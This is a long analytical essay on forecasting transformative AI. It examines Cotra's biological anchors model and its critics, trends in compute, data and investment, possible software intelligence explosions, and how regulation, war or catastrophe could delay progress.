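The last row of the table covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra assumed that if so, nobody would develop TAI this century. The model's probability of TAI by 2100 therefore cannot exceed 90%, however fast compute grows.

She kept the reserve small because evolution looks like a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Training AlphaStar took less computation than all the animals on Earth perform in one second, yet AlphaStar is far more capable than the jellyfish-like creatures that first had neurons. Evolution did not adjust animal populations to save computation, and survival is a noisy signal of intelligence. Researchers could run smaller populations and test directly for the abilities they want.

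Cotra thought someone could defend a reserve of 25%, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more. Gradient descent might be unable to find a transformative model at any scale, or the brain might do much more computation than she estimated, but she saw no strong reason to be confident of either.

### When the compute becomes affordable

Three trends determine when a project can pay for the training: better algorithms reduce the compute required, hardware gets cheaper, and companies spend more. Cotra gave each trend a growth rate and a limit.

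She based her estimate of algorithmic progress on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the compute required halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because researchers could aim directly at the image test but could not yet measure progress on a transformative task. She capped the total improvement after 2020 at levels ranging from about 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

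According to Epoch AI, one of the other two assumptions is that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. The other is that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra chose that limit by comparison with government megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

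A rough calculation shows that these limits largely determine the 2100 figure. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so after an improvement of six orders of magnitude it buys 10²³. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows by 3% a year, 1% of it will be about $2.2 trillion in 2100. The largest affordable training run is then about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the 2100 median of every anchor except evolution. Together, the anchors other than evolution carry 80% of the weight. Some of their upper tails remain unaffordable, but part of the evolution anchor's lower tail becomes affordable, so the total probability should be close to 80%.

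### What the model gives

Cotra's best guesses give a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 that someone can afford the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI). The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, she thought the model's probabilities of TAI itself were too high for 2030, about right for 2050 and too low for 2100. Unforeseen obstacles are more likely to matter in the short run, and researchers have more time to find cheaper ways to build TAI over a longer period.

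The same numbers imply that, in Cotra's model, if no one could afford the compute by 2050, the chance that someone could by 2100 would be (0.78 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47), or 58%. This is far above Davidson's base rate because decades of falling hardware prices would make the compute for most of the remaining anchors affordable.

Cotra also tried more pessimistic and more optimistic assumptions, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique of the forecasts Karnofsky drew from her work, quotes the results. Her most conservative plausible median was about 2090 and her most aggressive about 2040. She thought any probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 2% to 45% could be defensible. She could see herself arriving at a probability of 60% to 90% by 2100, with a best guess of 80%.

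The critique lists 60% as her "conservative estimate" for 2100. That figure is the bottom of the range she found reasonable, and it may differ from the model's result with her conservative inputs. The two should be close, though, since a median of 2090 implies slightly more than 50% by 2100.

The top of her range for 2036 is more than twenty times the bottom, while the top of her range for 2100 is only one and a half times the bottom. Opinions about compute affect the probability of TAI in the next decade much more than the probability by the end of the century.

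### How growth rates change the dates

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches a target *T* after log(*T*/10²³)/log *g* years. This simple projection ignores the limits. The table uses *g* = 3.6, which is roughly what Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts implied, and *g* = 10.7, which comes from later measurements.

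| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Reached at 3.6× a year | Reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The faster growth rate moves the medium-horizon date from 2041 to 2031. For someone planning around 2035, this determines whether half of Cotra's weighted anchors are reached by then. It makes no difference for 2100 in this table, because even the slower rate reaches the last anchor almost 50 years before then.

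Cotra's median is later than the 2041 in the table because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and eventually level off. Such limits on growth matter even more at the faster rate. Reaching the evolution anchor by 2037 would take a training run of about 5 × 10³² FLOP, with better algorithms making up the rest. At the hardware prices Cotra projected, that run would cost around $40 trillion, compared with about $70 billion for the medium-horizon run in 2031. The early dates in the last column are therefore much more credible than the late ones, if growth in compute continues for a few more years.

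### Testing the inputs against other forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Some of its questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the institute, ran the model with the superforecasters' answers but kept Cotra's estimates of how much compute TAI requires.

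| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, best guess | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

With the median inputs, the probability of TAI by 2070 is about 35%. The superforecasters' own forecasts of TAI were far lower. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, and the wording did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, the tournament asked about the retail price of chips, but large companies pay only a third to a half of that price.

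Spending made the largest difference. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, and their answers for later years imply that the cost would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Cotra expected a cost of $1 billion in 2025, which would grow to about $180 billion by 2040 at her rate of doubling. Many of the superforecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, while Cotra worked backwards from what companies could afford if they thought a transformative model was within reach.

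By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of the largest training run and of the compute a dollar buys had already exceeded the superforecasters' forecasts for the end of 2024. Hadshar found it striking that these forecasts went wrong so quickly, since the superforecasters made them after Cotra made hers and were predicting an earlier date. The model's 60% probability of TAI by 2100 is therefore best read as an estimate for a world in which spending stagnates. Even in that world, TAI by 2100 is more likely than not under the median inputs.

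Cotra revised her inputs in August 2022 and moved her median to 2040. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, large companies paid much less than the rental prices she had assumed, and training runs used about half of a chip's theoretical capacity instead of a third. But she had become more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

In 2023 Davidson extended the model to include AI's own contribution to AI research. As AI does more of the work of improving algorithms and hardware, progress toward the next generation of AI speeds up. Including this effect moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The extended model gave an 89% chance of full automation by 2100, only about eleven points higher than the earlier model's figure, although the two models do not forecast exactly the same event.

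### Testing the inputs against events

Scott Alexander reviewed the model's record in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs of Davidson's version against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of the results also apply to Cotra's version.

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They made a smaller error by not accounting for longer training runs. Their serious mistake was to expect algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a tripling each year. Total effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

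Most of that change comes from the error on algorithms. If the algorithms figure rises from 1.3 to 3.0 and everything else stays the same, growth rises from 3.6 to about 8.3 times a year, and the medium-horizon date in the table above moves from 2041 to about 2032.

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mostly on the image-recognition study. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Alexander explains that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the image test, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had also slowed the study's estimate further, which was the wrong direction. Even without that adjustment, the study implied improvement of only about 1.7 times a year.

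Alexander notes that the 2030 result matches current expectations, but agreement with opinion in 2026 does not show that the date is right. Events have tested the growth rates but not yet the anchors, which are estimates of how much compute is needed.

Alexander considers the seconds-long horizon ruled out, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, are working through tasks that take hours, and have not become transformative. However, this evidence is indirect. It comes from METR's time horizons, which measure completed tasks, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length concerns feedback during training. If a model learns mostly from short-horizon feedback and can then do hours of work, that supports the view that such training carries over to long tasks, which favours the anchors that require less compute.

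His claim that the choice of anchor matters less than it seems is better supported. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same median. The projection covers more than eleven orders of magnitude, so an error in a yearly growth rate compounds into a larger error than most disagreements about horizons would cause.

### Two criticisms of the model

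The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model rests on one assumption, that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, and here it stands for the falling price of compute. If compute gets cheaper for long enough, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even a simulation of all of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date. He added that AGI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption did not matter much.

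That reply is much better for 2035 than for 2100. A forecast for the second half of the century mostly concerns worlds in which TAI did not arrive early, and in those worlds the price of compute matters a great deal. If prices stayed at their 2020 level and Cotra's other assumptions held, the largest affordable run in 2100 would be $2.2 trillion × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That exceeds only one anchor's median, that of the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight. Nostalgebraist therefore identified one of the assumptions that the 2100 estimate most depends on.

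Faster algorithmic progress could make up for some of the loss. If efficiency triples every year, it improves about 700-fold in six years, and Cotra allowed a total improvement of only about a thousandfold by 2100 for the medium-horizon anchor. If Epoch AI's measurements apply to transformative tasks, algorithms have already made most of that improvement, and the limit was probably too low. The measurements may not fully apply, since they concern the tasks on which researchers now compare models. Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. Alexander concedes that this turned out to be the real problem.

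Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model is overconfident because it treats the rates at which compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve as single numbers, when they should be ranges that change over time. Hobbhahn also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. Cotra did publish optimistic and pessimistic variants and let readers change the inputs, but her best-guess model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as the dates many forecasters now consider most likely. Alexander thinks a formal treatment of the uncertainty might have shown how much depended on algorithms.

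Accepting Hobbhahn's criticism means being more uncertain about growth. This raises the probability of TAI by 2030, because a low probability can rise further than it can fall, but it probably lowers the probability by 2100. Faster growth can add at most 12 percentage points to Cotra's 78% for 2100, because the 10% reserve caps the estimate at 90%, while the superforecasters' most conservative inputs lower it by 47 points.

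A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued for using the model despite these problems, comparing it to the physical models that climate scientists use rather than to a line drawn through past temperatures. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use the model by raising the requirements and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data. On this view, forecasters should change the inputs they disagree with instead of averaging the model's answer with answers from cruder methods. That is good advice, but it makes the output depend on how good the forecaster's judgments about the inputs are.

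### What the compute projection supports for 2100

In 2020, Cotra excluded low estimates of the compute needed for TAI because nobody had built TAI with that much compute. The same reasoning now excludes more of those estimates. Effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, or about 1.5-million-fold in total, to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP, which is past the median of the lifetime anchor. Removing that anchor entirely lowers the probability of TAI by 2100 from 78% to (0.78 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 77%.

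The size of the reserve matters more. If it rises from 10% to 25% and the anchors keep their relative weights, the 78% falls to 65%. If the reserve stays at 10% and faster progress in algorithms brings nearly all the anchors within reach, the probability approaches 90%. So a forecaster who expects compute to keep growing can defend any probability from about 65% to 90% for 2100. Much of the choice within that range depends on whether the forecaster thinks a neural network trained with as much computation as evolution used would be enough, which trends in compute can't settle.

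## What could slow, halt or speed up the growth in computing power

Cotra's high probability for 2100 depends on compute getting cheaper for decades and on companies continuing to buy more of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that if the trend lasted until 2030, companies could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than they do now.

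| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Length of a training run | 1.4× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |

Training compute grows about fivefold a year because spending grows 3.5-fold and the computing power each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. Part of the spending pays for longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which extending them stops making economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

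A larger problem is that training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips, which can continue only while companies give training runs a rising share of all chips. Supply grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

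Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold, or 9-fold among the models with the best algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold for models of fixed size and a fixed amount of data.

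Some of this disagreement may arise because better algorithms help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, found that all the innovations tested together made small models only about eight times more efficient, while an earlier study had put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. At the scale of 2023's largest models, 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and amount of data.

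If these results hold, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is a by-product of bigger training runs, and it will slow when the runs stop growing. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their results to 10²³. Epoch AI considers better training data another important source of the gains.

### Lead times

Large increases in compute take longer to arrange than small ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company must wait at each level of investment.

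| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

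Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They prefer to fund a smaller increase, see how the products sell and then decide whether to continue. This cycle gets about a year longer with each tenfold increase. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that the longer cycles would delay this until about 2035.

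So far the biggest buyers have sped up instead. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies willing to pay can also build faster than usual. xAI, the developer of Grok, built its first large data centre in 122 days. But the longest waits in the table, for new chip factories, are still to come. Lead times should start to slow growth in the late 2020s but would not stop it.

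### Power and chips

OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt could power roughly a million American homes. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

In late 2025 LEAP's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing 2.5-fold a year, their combined capacity would pass that total during 2029. Either the experts' forecast was too low or both companies will have to slow down by then.

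Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and local opposition adds to the delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth that they cancelled over three years. That is small beside annual investment of close to $1 trillion. A shortage of power slows growth but does not end it, because companies can build where power is available and more efficient chips do more computation per gigawatt.

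Chip supply could become tight at about the same time. A finished AI chip needs a processor, fast memory and packaging that joins them, so a shortage of any one limits production. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that manufacturers could supply the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2030, enough for a training run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A training run with 3,000 times Grok 4's compute would use 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, in the upper part of that range. Buyers are already competing for chips, and the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026.

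### Money

Total investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of American GDP. The leading companies can still outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years.

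After that, their compute can grow only as fast as everyone's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment only doubled each year, it would still rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030 and to $32 trillion in 2032, which is roughly a quarter of today's world output. Growth at the present rate therefore has to end around 2030 unless AI has greatly accelerated the economy, in which case TAI under the growth definition would already be arriving.

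If annual investment stayed flat, computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. Companies would still add chips every year, and each year's chips would be better. At the current rate of improvement, the computing power that a fixed budget buys takes almost six years to grow tenfold, while training compute now grows tenfold in 17 months.

### Physical limits

Chips cannot improve forever. Cotra puts the limit at a millionfold improvement on 2020. Chips would reach it around 2055 if they improved by 49% a year, or around 2070 at the slower rate she projected.

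Physics also limits how energy-efficient chips can become. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. OpenAI ran the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s on 1.9 gigawatts. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation used about 10⁻¹² joules. If an operation erases around a thousand bits, ordinary chips could become at most a few hundred thousand times more efficient, and engineers may get stuck long before that.

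This limit is the only one that would end improvement in hardware, and it matters most for 2100. If chips in 2100 were only a thousand times more cost-effective than those of 2020, instead of a million, the largest affordable run under Cotra's spending limit would be about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 2 × 10³⁵. That would be less than the median requirement of the long-horizon anchor, and the anchors whose medians could still be met would carry 65% of her weight instead of 80%.

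### The argument that the chance falls after 2030

If compute drives AI progress and its growth must slow, TAI should be most likely to arrive while growth is fast. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. It would then take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in compute for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. If models at the end of the decade still lack the crucial abilities, the wait for those abilities could last decades.

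If each tenfold increase in training compute has a 10% chance of producing TAI, fivefold growth a year gives an annual hazard rate of about 7%. Suppose this pace lasts until the end of 2030, after which spending grows with the economy at 3% a year and chips' performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. The hazard rate then drops to about 2%. It drops again, to little more than 0.1%, around 2055, when compute stops getting cheaper.

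Under these assumptions, the cumulative probability from the end of 2026 is 26% by 2030, 32% by 2035, 54% by 2055 and 57% by 2100. The yearly probability is highest before 2031, but more than half of the total comes later, because 25 years of slow growth add up to more than four years of fast growth. The falling-hazard argument is therefore a good reason to doubt steady extrapolations from the 2020s, but it gives little reason to think that TAI will come this decade or not at all. It also suggests that growth in compute will add very little to the probability after the middle of the century.

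The right-hand column below shows Cotra's anchors with the same slowdown. In it, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2029 and then doubles each year. Cheaper chips and larger budgets contribute about 1.5-fold to that yearly doubling, and the rest comes from algorithmic progress, which slows in proportion.

| Anchor | Reached with no slowdown | Reached with a slowdown after 2029 |
|---|---|---|
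| Short horizon | 2028 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2030 | 2033 |
| Medium horizon | 2031 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 2035 | 2048 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2058 |

With the slowdown, computing power does not reach the medium- and long-horizon anchors, which Cotra gives a combined weight of 45%, until after 2035. It still reaches every anchor decades before 2100.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. In their model, effective compute determines the time horizon, and algorithms improve only as fast as companies can run experiments, which also takes compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

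They checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share their algorithms. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains tapered somewhat for the largest models. They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the simple trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

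Recent experience casts some doubt on such a strict link. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. More importantly, Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of researchers does not hold back progress, so their model rules out any speed-up from AI that does research.

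### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could make up for slower growth in compute by improving its own algorithms. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating on its own with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so the acceleration lasts only if each round of improvements adds enough research capacity to more than offset the added difficulty of the next round.

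Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that two things must improve quickly enough for an intelligence explosion: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. No number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading scientist, and running more copies of a limited model has the same problem. But a model that could do every task would achieve little if the available chips could run only a few copies.

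Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed one. Estimated from recent data, the return on capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that drew each uncertain input at random, 49% produced an explosion. The speed of efficiency gains mattered most. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

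The model behind the 49% counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed to test their ideas and to train new models, and a shortage of compute for either could stop the process, so the 49% is not a forecast that an explosion will happen.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable result by multiplying three quantities. They estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, and that a 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to an index of capabilities that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), below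 the 15% required. The actual gain is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but it also seems to be rising.

That result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. If it instead rises tenfold every year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort grows no faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. In their calculation, the same 9% would then be enough for progress to accelerate rather than fade.

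Economists also disagree about whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company can replace one input with the other. If it is above one, adding many more AI researchers could keep progress going with fixed compute, but if it is below one, the lack of compute eventually holds them back.

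Their simplest version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggested that compute and researchers are easy to interchange. They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which become more expensive as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both versions rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year, and on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The data are too weak to show which version is right.

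Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, but finds it unconvincing. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives much more weight to shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. The finding that better algorithms help large models more than small ones supports the more cautious view. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a ceiling set by training compute, so AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

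In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Even a smaller speed-up would substantially raise the probability of TAI by 2035. It would raise the probability by 2100 less, because many of the futures it affects would have reached TAI by then anyway. It matters for 2100 mainly if chips stop improving early, which is also when a strict compute bottleneck would limit progress most.

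### Delays and permanent halts

Governments, wars or disasters could stop AI development for a time. How much this lowers the probability depends on how long the stoppage lasts. The table uses a constant hazard rate of 2% a year and assumes the stoppage starts at the end of 2026 and work resumes afterwards at the same rate.

| Length of stoppage | TAI by 2035 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 78% |
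| Six months | 16% | 77% |
| Five years | 8% | 75% |
| Thirty years | 0% | 59% |
| Beyond 2100 | 0% | 0% |

A five-year delay halves the probability of transformative AI by 2035 but lowers the probability by 2100 by only three percentage points. A stoppage has to last for decades to lower the 2100 probability much.

Forecasters mostly expect much milder government action. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, soon after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. Such restrictions affect who can use a model and when, but do not stop companies from training the next one.

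More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calling for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Having tools to slow development would make a treaty easier to enforce, but it would not commit anyone to a ban lasting 74 years.

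A long ban would also have to become stricter over time. Suppose a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP but allowed research on algorithms to continue. If efficiency tripled every year, a legal run after ten years would be as good as one of 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP today. At Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate, which may be more realistic when models cannot grow, it would match one of about 10²⁸ FLOP. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research. Enforcement would also get harder as chips became cheaper.

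A war over Taiwan would probably delay growth in computing power, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips and a war could cut off most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build. Recovery could take a decade, since other countries would also have to replace suppliers and skilled workers. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running in the meantime. A 20% chance of a ten-year stoppage starting soon would lower the 2035 figure in the table by about three percentage points and the 2100 figure by about one.

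A global catastrophe could last longer. LEAP's panellists made forecasts about events that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
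|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Subtracting all of that from the probability of TAI would be a mistake. In that scenario, AI is already close to transformative by 2030, so most of the risk comes after TAI arrives.

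The slow scenario is more relevant to whether TAI arrives later in the century. In that scenario, the experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so a 2% risk from AI implies about 7% from all causes. Many disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave universities, factories and written knowledge in place, and research could resume within decades. If a third of such disasters ended AI development for the rest of the century, the chance of a disaster halting it for that long would be about 2%.

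The probability of a lasting ban is harder to estimate, but its effect on the forecast is simple to calculate. A 10% chance of a halt that starts soon and lasts past 2100 would reduce a 78% forecast to 70%. The chance of such a halt would have to be more than a third to bring the forecast below 50%.

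## Subtracting for bottlenecks in data, training environments and the economy

Cotra's projection assumes that TAI follows once someone can pay for the training. Karnofsky doubted that compute was the only major obstacle, because researchers must also find a way for the model to attempt a hard task an enormous number of times and have each attempt scored. This could be extremely hard to arrange for some crucial tasks, and other tasks might be impossible to learn by trial and error.

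Karnofsky thought 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments, which was one reason he didn't put the probability of TAI by 2036 above 50%. He considered 80 years a long time to solve the same problem, since it was longer than programmable digital computers had existed.

### Text and its replacements

Language models first learn from human writing. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of usable human text was about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that models would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

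A rough calculation gives a date inside that range. By a common rule of thumb, training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter, and it takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, then needs about 40 trillion tokens. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run that uses all 300 trillion tokens would be about 55 times as large. If training compute grows fivefold a year, companies would reach that size in early 2028, two and a half years after Grok 4's release. They may reach it later, since they now spend part of their training compute on practice in environments instead of on text.

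Finding more text would not help for long. Ten times as much text would support a hundredfold increase in compute, and at the recent pace compute grows that much in less than three years. Forecasters should therefore assume that human text will run short, and ask how well other data can replace it.

One replacement is synthetic data, meaning text that models write. It works best when something other than the model checks the output, such as tests for a computer program or software that verifies proofs. Without such a check, a model trained on its own writing mostly learns its own habits and mistakes. Using synthetic data to make up for a shortage of text therefore depends on reliable scoring.

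AI companies have bought and built training environments quickly. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Even ten times that sum would be a fraction of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. So money is probably not what limits the supply of environments, and it is harder to buy the time to build them and ways to score a model's work in them.

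### The cost of slow feedback

Training on a task takes roughly

attempts needed × length of one attempt ÷ attempts run in parallel.

Suppose a model needs a million scored attempts. If the company can run 10,000 at once, it needs 100 rounds, and the total time depends on how long each attempt takes to produce a score.

| Time until an attempt gets a score | Training time, 10,000 in parallel | Training time, 100,000 in parallel |
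|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| One hour | 4 days | 10 hours |
| One day | 100 days | 10 days |
| One month | 8 years | 10 months |
| One year | 100 years | 10 years |

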